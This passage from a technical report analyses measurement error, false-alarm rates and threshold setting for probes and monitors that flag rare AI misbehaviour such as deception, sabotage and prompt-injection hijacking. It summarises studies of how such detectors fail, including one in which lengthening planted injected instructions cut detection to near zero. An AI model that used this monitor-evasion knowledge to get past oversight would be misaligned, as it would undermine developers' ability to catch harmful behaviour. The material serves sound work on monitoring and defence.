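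Measurement error shrinks estimated effects severely when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a probe's score is 1 for harmful texts and 0 for harmless ones, plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives an AUROC of about 0.92. On a balanced test set, the behaviour has a variance of 0.25, the same as the error, so the reliability is 0.5. In traffic where 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful, the variance of the behaviour is about 0.00001 and the reliability is 0.00004. A study that related this raw score to complaints would find one 25,000th of the true effect.

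### Flags as the outcome

Now suppose the developer counts flags and compares two groups of conversations, such as those with an old and a new model. If a group has a prevalence of $\pi$, its flag rate is

$$p = \mathrm{TPR}\,\pi + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\pi) = \mathrm{FPR} + J\pi$$

where $J$ is TPR minus FPR. Statisticians know $J$ as Youden's index. If the error is non-differential, meaning that the TPR and the FPR are the same in both groups, the FPR drops out of the difference:

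$$p_1 - p_0 = J(\pi_1 - \pi_0)$$

In the million-conversation example, $J$ is $0.80 - 0.001 = 0.799$. If the behaviour doubles from 1 to 2 in 100,000, the flag rate therefore rises by about 80% of the true increase. The ratio of the flag rates is only about 1.008, because both rates include the false alarms.

Independent errors in a continuous outcome leave the slope unchanged, but errors in a yes-or-no outcome shrink the difference between groups because they depend on the truth. An error on a harmful conversation can only be a miss, and an error on a harmless one can only be a false alarm, so the errors pull the two groups' rates together. In *Misclassification in 2 × 2 Tables* (1954), the biostatistician Irwin Bross showed that when both groups have the same error rates, a significance test remains valid but loses power.

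*A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* (Moore, Amin and colleagues, 2014) gives a medical example, from studies that find deaths or illnesses by matching people's names to a registry. Suppose 10% of one group and 5% of another have the event, so the true risk ratio is 2, and the matching has a TPR of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The observed rates are 13.5% and 9.25%. The difference of 4.25 points is 85% of the true 5 points, as $J = 0.85$ implies, but the observed risk ratio is only 1.46.

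If there were no false positives, the TPR would cancel and the ratio would be correct even if the matching missed most events. Moore and colleagues therefore advise researchers to favour specificity over sensitivity, especially for rare events. With a specificity of 99.9% and a TPR of 99%, they obtain an observed ratio of 1.98 when 10% of the higher-risk group has the event, but 1.83 when only 1% does. A probe with the same specificity would shrink the ratio far more for behaviour a thousand times rarer. In the million-conversation example, the FPR would have to fall from 0.1% to 0.0008% for a doubling to appear as even a 50% increase.

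### Flags as the predictor

A developer might also use flags to study the consequences of a behaviour. Suppose users complain after 60% of harmful conversations and 10% of harmless ones, a difference of 50 points. The developer compares complaint rates for flagged and unflagged conversations. If complaints depend on the behaviour and not on whether the probe flagged it, each group's rate depends only on its share of harmful conversations, so

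$$\text{observed difference} = (\text{precision} - q) \times \text{true difference}$$

where $q$ is the share of harmful conversations among the unflagged ones. In the million-conversation example, the precision is about 0.008 and $q$ is about 0.000002. The flagged conversations have a complaint rate of 10.4% and the unflagged ones 10.0%, so the 50-point difference looks like 0.4 points. A developer who took this at face value would conclude that the behaviour hardly bothers users, although nearly all the flags were false alarms.

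This shrinking factor is related to $J$:

$$\text{precision} - q = J\,\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{p(1-p)}$$

The fraction compares the variance of the behaviour with the variance of the flag. Flags are about 100 times as common as the behaviour here, so a factor of 0.8 becomes 0.008. On a balanced test set, the same probe would have a factor of 0.83, so the 50-point difference would appear as about 42 points.

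Catching every harmful conversation would raise the factor only from 0.008 to 0.010. Cutting the FPR tenfold, with the TPR still at 80%, would raise it to 0.074.

### Biases away from zero

Measurement error can enlarge an estimated effect as well as shrink it, even when the errors are the same in every group. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* describes the belief that error can only shrink an effect as a common misconception. Researchers who hold this belief sometimes treat an estimate from noisy data as a safe lower bound.

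Combining conversations into groups can reverse the bias. Suppose a developer plots the complaint rate of each product against its flag rate. Differences in flag rate between products are only $J$ times the differences in prevalence, but differences in complaint rate do not shrink. The slope is therefore $1/J$ times the true one, or about 25% too steep in the example, whereas comparing single conversations kept less than 1% of the effect. This assumes that every product has the same error rates and enough traffic to make chance variation negligible. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* describes the same reversal in epidemiology, where misclassified exposure biases results toward zero in studies of individuals and away from zero in studies of groups.

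When a regression has several predictors, measurement error in one can create an apparent effect of another. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) warns that this bias grows as the error grows. Suppose true deception increases complaints by $\beta$, and conversation length has no effect but correlates at 0.5 with true deception. True deception and length each have a variance of 1, and the deception score has a reliability of 0.5. A regression on the score and length gives the score a coefficient of $0.43\beta$ and length a coefficient of $0.29\beta$. The score captures only part of deception's effect, and the regression attributes some of the rest to length. A developer might then shorten conversations to reduce complaints, even though length has no effect on them.

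Correlated errors can make unrelated quantities appear correlated. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* gives the example of patients who report both an exposure and an illness on the same questionnaire. Probes could have the same problem if a deception score and a misuse score both respond to crime fiction. If each score has a reliability of 0.5 and their errors correlate at 0.6, the scores correlate at 0.3 even if deception and misuse are unrelated.

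Berkson error, which the statistician Joseph Berkson described in 1950, is a kind of random error that causes no bias in a linear regression. The true values scatter around the recorded ones, so the error is independent of the recorded value. For example, a developer might know the average level of deception for each customer and assign it to all of that customer's conversations. If the averages are correct, the estimated slope is unbiased, but it is less precise than one based on each conversation's own level.

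### Error rates that differ between model versions

The assumption of equal error rates is especially doubtful when a developer compares two versions of a model. If the groups have different error rates, the difference in flag rates is

$$p_1 - p_0 = (\mathrm{FPR}_1 - \mathrm{FPR}_0) + J_1\pi_1 - J_0\pi_0$$

The estimated effect includes the full change in the false positive rate (FPR), but the behaviour contributes only in proportion to its prevalence. The table shows how a small change in the FPR would affect the million-conversation example.

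| | Harmful conversations per million | FPR | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 0.10% | 1,008 |
| New model, behaviour doubles | 20 | 0.10% | 1,016 |
| New model, only the FPR changes | 10 | 0.11% | 1,108 |
| New model, behaviour halves and the FPR changes | 5 | 0.11% | 1,104 |

In the last row, the new model is better but gets about 10% more flags, because the rise in the false positive rate adds 100 false flags.

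Probes are prone to this problem because updating the model changes the activations they read. Fujita and Hattori (2026), in *When AI Generates Covariates*, propose a strict rule for AI-generated variables in clinical experiments, under which any update to the generating model creates a new version of the variable. By that rule, probe scores from before and after an update are different measurements until the developer has compared their error rates.

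Error rates can differ even if the noise in the scores is identical. *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* reports a simulation in which adding the same kind of random error to every test result appeared to misclassify different shares of infected and uninfected individuals. The same can happen with a probe, because cases near the threshold are easier to misclassify. Suppose the threshold is 3 and the scores have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. If one model's blunt lies score 4 on average and another's subtler lies score 3.5, the probe catches 84% of the blunt lies and 69% of the subtle ones, so the second model looks safer even if both lie equally often.

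Checking the average error might not reveal any of this. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on language models that stand in for survey participants, gives a case with two groups of equal size, where the errors average $+\delta/2$ in one and $-\delta/2$ in the other. The overall average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by $\delta$. Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, advise against guessing the direction of such biases. They consider differential error the most defensible default assumption, because validation studies are usually too small to rule it out.

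Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in which differential error reversed the result. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. A third model, Mistral Large, graded the answers poorly, with a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Its raw grades showed Gemma as 12.7 points less accurate than Qwen.

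Fiedler then corrected the grades by dividing by $J$, using one set of error rates for both models. This made the result worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). Dividing by $J$ also divides any mismatch in the error rates by $J$, which magnifies it most when the judge is poor. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++, which relies more on human labels when the judge is poor, got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at 14.9 points. These judges were unusually weak, and a probe with a $J$ of 0.8 would magnify a mismatch by a factor of only 1.25. For rare behaviour, though, even an unmagnified mismatch can be many times larger than the effect.

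### Correcting for the error

A developer who knows the reliability of a score can correct the estimated slope by dividing it by the reliability. In the example with four conversations, this gives the true slope of $2/0.5 = 4$. But the reliability usually has to come from a source other than the scores under study.

One source is repeated measurement. If two scores measure the same quantity equally well and have independent errors, the correlation between them equals their reliability. The developer can also use one score as an instrument for the other:

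$$\hat\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W_2, Y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(W_2, W_1)}$$

If the errors are independent, both covariances contain only the variance of $X$, and their ratio is $\beta$. Running a probe twice on the same activations doesn't provide a second measurement, because the score will be the same. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) proposes an instrumental-variable method based on random splits of the data. A developer could adapt this by training two probes on separate halves of the labelled examples. This would correct for errors that came from the particular examples in each half, but not for errors caused by a misleading cue that appears in both.

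Shared errors make the scores look more reliable than they are. Suppose $X$ has a variance of 1 and each probe's error also has a variance of 1, half of it shared with the other probe. The true reliability is 0.5, but the correlation between the probes is 0.75. Dividing the observed slope by 0.75 recovers only two thirds of the true slope.

*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) applied repeated measurement to occupation scores from two of Anthropic's models, Haiku and Sonnet, and estimated a reliability of 0.88 from their disagreement. Using each model's scores as an instrument for the other's raised the coefficient in a wage equation from 0.080 to 0.100. The paper says the reliability predicts exactly this 25% increase, but dividing the original coefficient by 0.88 gives an increase of only 14%. Either the instrument corrected for something besides random error or the difference is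 due to chance. Two models from one developer may also make some of the same mistakes, in which case the estimated reliability is too high.

*Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) used synthetic data, so the true effects were known. Before correction, its estimates were 81% to 88% as large as the true effects. Dividing them by the reliability worked well in its main analysis, but according to the paper, this method may overcorrect when relationships are strongly non-linear.

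Correction makes estimates more variable. Dividing a slope by a reliability of 0.5 doubles both the slope and its standard error, so the evidence that an effect exists is no stronger. Uncertainty about the reliability adds further error. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, the true correlation was 0.80, but Spearman's correction gave values from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1.

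For flags, error rates usually come from a validated subsample, in which people establish the truth for some of the cases. The developer estimates the TPR and FPR from it and divides the difference in flag rates by $J$. If error rates differ between the groups, the developer has to correct each group's flag rate with that group's error rates. To check a study that found deaths through record matching, Moore and colleagues used 7,869 prisoners whose survival was already known. The matching had a TPR of 88.4% and an FPR of 0.3%. Correction only raised the risk ratio for prisoners with a psychiatric admission from 2.03 to 2.09, because deaths were common enough to outnumber the false matches.

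The correction is much less stable when the observed rate is close to the FPR. Cappelleri and Chambers (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, corrected results from a trial of sildenafil (Viagra) that used a questionnaire to judge whether the treatment had worked. The questionnaire had an FPR of 12%, and 14% of the placebo group counted as successes. Correction lowered that rate to 2% and raised the ratio between the groups from 3.5 to 18.8. If one fewer placebo patient had counted as a success, the corrected ratio would have been about 35. With a less accurate cut-off, the correction produced 116.5 successes among 112 patients.

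In the million-conversation example, the flag rate is normally barely above the FPR, as it was in the placebo group. If the error rates are known and are the same in both months, a doubling of the behaviour from one month to the next adds 8 flags, with a standard error of about 45. Correcting for the error rates converts this to an increase of 10 harmful conversations, with a standard error of 56. If the developer also has to estimate the FPR for each model version, a sample of 10,000 harmless conversations would contain about 10 false flags. The estimated FPR would then have a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points, three times the change that added 100 flags in the table above.

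A validated subsample also allows regression calibration, which replaces each score with the average true value for cases with that score. In the example with four conversations, scores of −2, 0 and 2 correspond to average true levels of −1, 0 and 1. The outcomes average 6, 10 and 14 at these levels, so the slope is again 4. This turns the original error into Berkson error, so the bias disappears. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* in nutrition research stresses that the usual linear version needs a linear relation between the score and the reference measurement, constant scatter around it, and all important covariates in the calibration model. For rare behaviour, the subsample also has to contain some harmful conversations. A random 10,000 conversations would include one only about 10% of the time, so the developer would have to oversample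 high-scoring conversations and reweight the results.

Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) adds extra noise to the scores, records how the slope falls, and extends the trend back to zero error. In the four-conversation example, the original error has a variance of 1 and the slope is 2. Adding noise with a variance of 1 lowers the slope to 1.33, and adding noise with a variance of 2 lowers it to 1. The correct curve through these points reaches 4 at zero total error, but a quadratic, a common choice, reaches only 3. The result depends on the shape of the curve as well as the assumed size of the original error. *Measurement Error in Nonlinear Models* (Carroll, Ruppert and colleagues, 2006) covers both SIMEX and regression calibration, and is the standard reference for cases where dividing by the reliability is only approximate.

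*What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), a study of interview answers, applied SIMEX to scores from language-model judges. It estimated the amount of noise from Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters. After this correction, an answer's relevance to the research question remained by far the best predictor of its quality, but some other characteristics were no longer statistically significant. This method would underestimate the error if raters made the same mistakes, as it would for two probes that respond to the same cue.

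A developer without good validation data can still calculate how far plausible errors would move the result. Goldstein and colleagues describe a probabilistic version, which draws the uncertain error rates many times and repeats the analysis with each draw. In the million-conversation example, suppose flags rise by 8 after a model update, and the developer knows only that the FPR changed by no more than 0.01 percentage points in either direction. Even ignoring chance variation, the calculated change in harmful conversations ranges from a fall of 115 per million to a rise of 135. Because there were only 10 harmful conversations to begin with, the possible range is from a fall of 10 to a rise of 135.

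## Detection rates when false alarms must be few

The precision of a probe depends on its TPR, its FPR and the prevalence $\pi$. Correct flags make up a share $\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}$ of all cases and false flags a share $(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}$, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

The table gives the precision of a probe with a TPR of 80%.

| Prevalence | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% |
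|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 45% | 89% | 98.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% | 44% | 89% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 7.4% | 44% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

A tenfold fall in prevalence lowers precision about as much as a tenfold rise in the FPR. The reason is easier to see in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

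With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 0.1%, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 800. That is strong evidence, but at a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, a flag would have to multiply the odds by about 100,000 for half of all flags to be correct. Raising the TPR to 100% would only increase the factor to 1,000. If the TPR stayed at 80%, the FPR would have to fall to 0.0008%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems. Its example is a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, for a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. With an FPR of 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of 67%, and one that caught 70% would have a precision of 58%. With an FPR of 0.1%, even a detector that caught every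 intrusion would have a precision of about 2%.

Axelsson thought that a security officer would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false. He had no experiments from computer security to support this, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Several published detectors had false positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than his requirement allowed. He concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system, and that developers should judge it against the number of intrusions they expect to find. The precision a system needs depends on what happens after a flag. Many more false alarms are tolerable if a flag leads to a second review that takes few resources than if it leads to automatic blocking.

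### Why AUROC is a poor guide at low false positive rates

AUROC equals the average TPR over all possible false positive rates, as *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) explains:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \mathrm{TPR}(f)\,df$$

The AUROC is the average of $\mathrm{TPR}(f)$ over all FPRs $f$ from 0 to 1, where $\mathrm{TPR}(f)$ is the TPR at the threshold where the FPR is $f$. A developer who can tolerate an FPR of at most 0.1% uses only a thousandth of this range, and the other 99.9% determines nearly all of the AUROC.

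A probe's AUROC can differ widely from its detection rate at a low false positive rate (FPR), as two extreme cases show. Suppose one probe scores every harmful case below the top 0.2% of harmless cases but above all the others. Its AUROC is 0.998, but it detects nothing at an FPR of 0.1%. A second probe scores 80% of harmful cases above every harmless one and ranks the remaining 20% at random among the harmless cases. Its AUROC is only 0.90, but it can detect 80% of harmful cases with no false alarms.

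For less extreme cases, a common model assumes that the scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same spread. Measure scores in standard deviations, let harmless cases average 0 and harmful ones $d$, and write $\Phi(x)$ for the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{TPR} = \Phi(d - z)$$

where $z$ is the threshold that gives the chosen FPR. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to $d = 2.33$. The threshold for an FPR of 1% is also 2.33, so exactly half the harmful cases score above it. For an FPR of 0.1% the threshold rises to 3.09, and only 22% of harmful cases exceed it.

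| AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% | 33% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 74% |

Under this model, the probe in the million-conversation example would need an AUROC of 0.997 to catch 80% of harmful conversations at an FPR of 0.1%.

Real scores need not follow a normal distribution, especially in the tails. The TPR at an FPR of 0.01% depends on the highest-scoring 1 in 10,000 harmless texts, which might be a few unusual kinds of text, such as crime fiction. *AgentDecept* reports a probe whose results differ sharply from the normal model's predictions. The probe detects false claims in agents' reports to users by reading the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash, a second model that processes the agents' transcripts. For its AUROC of 0.979, the normal model predicts a TPR of 71% at an FPR of 1%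 and 89% at an FPR of 5%, but the measured rates were 19% and 100%.

This comparison is rough because the test had only 37 deceptive transcripts, of which the probe caught seven (19%), and because the researchers set the FPR per turn but counted the TPR per transcript. Still, a developer who relied on the AUROC would have expected the probe to catch most deceptive transcripts at an FPR of 1%, but it missed most of them.

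Detectors with similar AUROCs can also have very different detection rates at a low FPR. In *Telling FIBS*, the best probes and the best text monitors had AUROCs within about one percentage point of each other on two sets of simulated sabotage tasks. But at an FPR of 1% per step, one probe on a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model flagged a larger share of the steps after sabotage began than a text monitor built on the model Kimi K3 did, by 25 to 28 percentage points.

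Those figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers set each threshold on the test data. On the second set of tasks, which had long episodes, they also had to ask the agent specifically about a "hidden side task" to avoid false positives. A developer who does not know what form sabotage will take may not be able to ask such a specific question. The researchers warn that false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments.

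Statisticians disagree about whether any of this is a fault of AUROC. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) lists about 20 papers that call AUROC "optimistic" when positives are rare, and rejects the claim as vague and untrue. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) also finds no grounds for calling AUROC misleading. Both are right that AUROC correctly measures how well a detector ranks cases at any prevalence, but it does not determine how many cases a probe will catch at a very low FPR.

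Instead, researchers often recommend AUPRC, the area under a curve of precision against TPR. It gives more weight to high thresholds but, like precision, depends on how common the harmful behaviour is in the test set. Another option is to compute the AUROC over low false positive rates only, but a range of 0 to 10%, for example, is still a hundred times too wide for a developer who needs 0.1%. For that developer, the most useful figure is the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

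### What noise in the score costs

Suppose a probe's scores become noisier, for example because it responds to irrelevant details of wording. Under the normal model, noise reduces the separation $d$ by a factor of $\sqrt{r}$, where $r$ is the within-class reliability. This is the share of the variance among harmful cases alone, or among harmless cases alone, that does not come from the added noise. Unlike the reliability of a score across all traffic, it does not shrink when the behaviour is rare. Rosner, Tworoger and Qiu (2015), in *Correcting AUC for Measurement Error*, give a formula by the statistician Faraggi that is equivalent to

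$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{r}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})\right)$$

If the noise has the same variance as the original scores within each class, $r$ is 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.95 falls to 0.88. The table shows how the TPR changes when the developer adjusts the threshold to keep the FPR constant.

| Within-class reliability | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.01% FPR |
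|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no added noise) | 0.95 | 50% | 22% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25% | 7% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 12% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 6% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The TPR falls by a larger proportion at stricter thresholds. Halving the reliability halves the TPR at an FPR of 1%, but cuts it by two thirds at 0.1% and by more than three quarters at 0.01%. As the noise grows, the TPR falls toward the FPR, because a score that is pure noise flags the same share of harmful and harmless cases. Since the developer has set the FPR close to zero, a very noisy probe catches almost no harmful cases.

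If the developer instead leaves the threshold unchanged in the example with an AUROC of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.1%, noise that halves the reliability raises the FPR to 1.4%, because it pushes many more harmless scores over the threshold. The TPR also rises, from 22% to 29%, so the probe would appear to have improved in a test on harmful cases alone. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, however, its precision would have fallen by a factor of about 11.

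*Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* reports a similar effect in a simulation that added random error to real blood test results for brucellosis, a disease of cattle and people. The results came from 126 infected and 656 uninfected animals. With the larger of two normally distributed errors, the AUROC fell only from 0.973 to 0.933. When results of at least 0.5 counted as positive, true positives barely changed, from 102 to 103, but false positives rose from 5 to 34, raising the FPR from 0.8% to 5.2%. A positive result multiplied the odds of infection by about 105 without the added error and by about 16 with it.

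The same simulation shows that AUROC can stay the same when all the scores shift. Adding 0.1 to every raw reading, on top of the smaller random error, gave the same AUROC (0.959) as subtracting 0.1, but 6 uninfected animals exceeded the threshold in one case and 13 in the other. A model update that shifts every probe score could double the false alarms without changing the AUROC.

Rosner and colleagues use repeated measurements of the same people to estimate what the AUROC would be without noise. Their method also works when the scores are not normally distributed. In a study that used a urine test to identify women with abnormal kidney function, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.589 to 0.618. A corrected AUROC helps a developer decide whether reducing the noise is worth the effort, but the uncorrected one describes the probe in use, because its scores are still noisy.

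### Wrong labels in the test set

A low measured TPR may also be the fault of the test. Suppose 10% of the cases labelled harmful are in fact harmless. A probe with a true TPR of 80% and an FPR of 0.1% then has a measured TPR of

$$0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 0.1\% \approx 72\%$$

Unlike noisy scores, wrong labels lower the measured TPR without reducing the number of harmful conversations the probe catches in live traffic. Of 100 cases labelled harmful, the probe passes 28, of which 18 are real misses and 10 are harmless cases with the wrong label. A developer could find such errors by having people check the labels, and the check should cover the flagged cases as well as the apparent misses, because removing wrong labels from the misses alone can only raise the measured TPR.

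The apparent loss is smaller if the mislabelled texts resemble harmful ones, which is often why they were mislabelled. If the probe flagged 40% of them, the measured TPR would be 76%.

Harmful cases mislabelled as harmless distort the measured FPR far more when the true FPR is low. If 1 in 1,000 cases labelled harmless is actually harmful, a probe with a TPR of 80% will correctly flag most of these, but the test will count each flag as a false alarm. A true FPR of 0.1% will then appear as 0.18%.

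Label errors can lower a probe's actual detection rate, as well as its measured one, when a developer uses the test to set the threshold. Suppose 0.74% of the cases labelled harmless in a test set were actually harmful, matching the label error rate in *Telling FIBS*, and a probe ranked every harmful case above every harmless one. To bring the measured FPR down to 0.1%, the developer would have to raise the threshold until about 86% of the mislabelled cases fell below it. If those cases are typical of harmful ones, this perfect probe would catch only about 14% of harmful conversations in live traffic.

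A random sample of live traffic largely avoids this problem if the behaviour is rare. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, treating every sampled conversation as harmless would add less than 0.001 percentage points to the measured FPR.

### Detectors for hijacked agents

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) is the most thorough recent study of these problems, though it does not test probes. It tests detectors for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email. The detectors use records of the agent's tool calls, not activations, and score each session after it has finished. A developer can therefore infer little about a probe's accuracy from theirs, but the rarity of attacks affects precision in the same way for both.

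The researchers first audited 11 published evaluations of such detectors. In test sets that contained both normal and anomalous examples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the examples. None of the evaluations varied this share, and six did not test on data from a second benchmark or source. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed better evaluations.

They then trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent runs, and set each threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. One, a logistic regression, used the number of calls to each tool and features such as the length of the run. It had an AUROC of 0.879, a TPR of 77% and an FPR of 19%. On the test set, where about half the runs were attacks, these rates give a precision of 80%. If 2% of runs were attacks, the precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms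 for each correct one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, it would be 0.4%. A neural network that read the order of the tool calls had an only slightly higher AUROC, 0.936, but its precision at a 2% attack rate would be 24%, three times that of the logistic regression.

The precision also depended on which harmless sessions the test included. Some of AgentDrift's harmless sessions are "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell from attacks. The logistic regression flagged 39% of these, compared with 12% of ordinary harmless sessions. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. The 7.6% figure came from a mixture in which 27% of the harmless sessions were hard negatives. A developer who knows the attack rate exactly could therefore misjudge the precision by a factor of three if they are wrong about the mix of harmless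 sessions.

The detectors performed worse with new tools. When the researchers hid all the tool names at test time, the neural network's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 and its FPR at the original threshold rose from 4.5% to 74%. The logistic regression, with an AUROC of 0.787, now ranked sessions better than the network. Much of the network's problem was that its training included no unknown tools, so its output for them was arbitrary. Randomly replacing some tool names with an "unknown" marker during training kept the FPR at 7% or below, although the AUROC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794.

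None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift worked on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real models. Their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The logistic regression flagged 22.4% of harmless runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones. The same kinds of detector could do the task when the researchers trained them on other AgentDojo runs, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.996.

Surface cues probably explain part of the failure. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless runs but only 5% of attacks. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed strings from the attackers' text appeared in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no harmless run, so searching for them gave an AUROC of 0.998. The detectors also relied on the length of what the agent read, which an attacker can change. Adding 1,200 characters to each planted instruction in AgentDrift lowered the logistic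 regression's TPR from 77% to 3% and the neural network's from 68% to zero. The researchers did not test whether the longer instructions would still have hijacked the agents.

One detector, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did transfer. It has a language model judge whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request, and it needs no training on either benchmark. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930, though this may be optimistic because Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo. The released decision rule flagged 90% of hijacked runs but also 17% of harmless ones. At a 2% attack rate, just under 10% of flagged runs would be hijacked.

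With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the FPR on AgentDojo fell to 3.8% and the precision rose to 32%. The 95% interval for precision was wide, from 20% to 59%, because there were only 392 harmless runs. On AgentDrift, the same judge flagged 31% of harmless runs, and its precision was 5.4%. Even an FPR of 3.8% would be far too high for rarer behaviour. If 1 session in 100,000 were hijacked, it would produce more than 4,000 false alarms for each hijacked session the judge caught.

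## Choosing a threshold that holds in use

A developer can set a threshold without any examples of the harmful behaviour, usually by scoring a calibration set of harmless cases and picking a threshold that few of them exceed. Harmless cases are plentiful, but a strict threshold depends on the few highest scores in the set, which vary widely by chance.

### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

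*A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a paper on detecting adversarial inputs, gives the standard rule. Let $n$ be the number of harmless calibration cases and $\alpha$ the target FPR. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold to the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 cases and a target of 0.1%, this is the highest score. A new harmless case from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds all 999 calibration scores with probability 0.1%. With fewer than 999 cases, no calibration score is high enough for this target, and the rule sets the threshold to infinity, so the probe never flags anything.

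This rule meets the target only on average over many calibration sets. With 19 cases and a target of 5%, the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. If many developers set thresholds this way, their average FPR would be 5%, but about 38% of them would have an FPR above 5%.

A developer who wants to be confident about one particular threshold needs more cases. Suppose the threshold is the highest of $m$ independent harmless scores. Its true FPR exceeds $\alpha$ only if none of the $m$ cases came from the top share $\alpha$ of harmless scores. Each case falls outside that share with probability $1-\alpha$, so all of them do with probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep this risk at or below $\delta$, the developer needs

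$$(1-\alpha)^m \le \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

| Target FPR | Minimum cases, target met on average | Minimum cases, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

When the target $\alpha$ is small, the minimum at 95% confidence is about $3/\alpha$. *Neyman-Pearson classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2018) develops thresholds of this kind for tasks such as disease diagnosis and spam detection, where one type of error has to stay below a limit.

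The minimum of 59 harmless cases is enough for a finite threshold, but that threshold may miss many harmful cases. The highest of 59 harmless scores has an average FPR of 1.7%, well below the 5% the developer was willing to accept. Under the normal model from the previous section, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch 58% of harmful cases at an FPR of 1.7%, compared with 75% at 5%. With more harmless cases, the developer can use a lower-ranked score as the threshold. With 372, for example, the 12th highest score keeps the FPR below 5% with 95% confidence.

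*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the FPR varies with the size of the calibration set. It applied the average rule, with a target of 1%, to a classifier for phishing and spam emails. With 100 legitimate emails, the FPR averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so some calibration sets gave an FPR above the target. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points. The paper recommends using at least 1,000.

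Developers of popular chatbots can easily collect 30,000 conversations, and if the behaviour is rare they can treat a random sample as harmless. But at a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, a sample of that size has about a 26% chance of containing a harmful conversation. If that conversation scores highest, its score becomes the threshold, which lowers the TPR just as mislabelled test cases do. A larger sample reduces this problem. With a million conversations, developers could use about the 950th highest score for a target of 0.1%, and the ten or so harmful conversations expected in the sample would barely affect the threshold.

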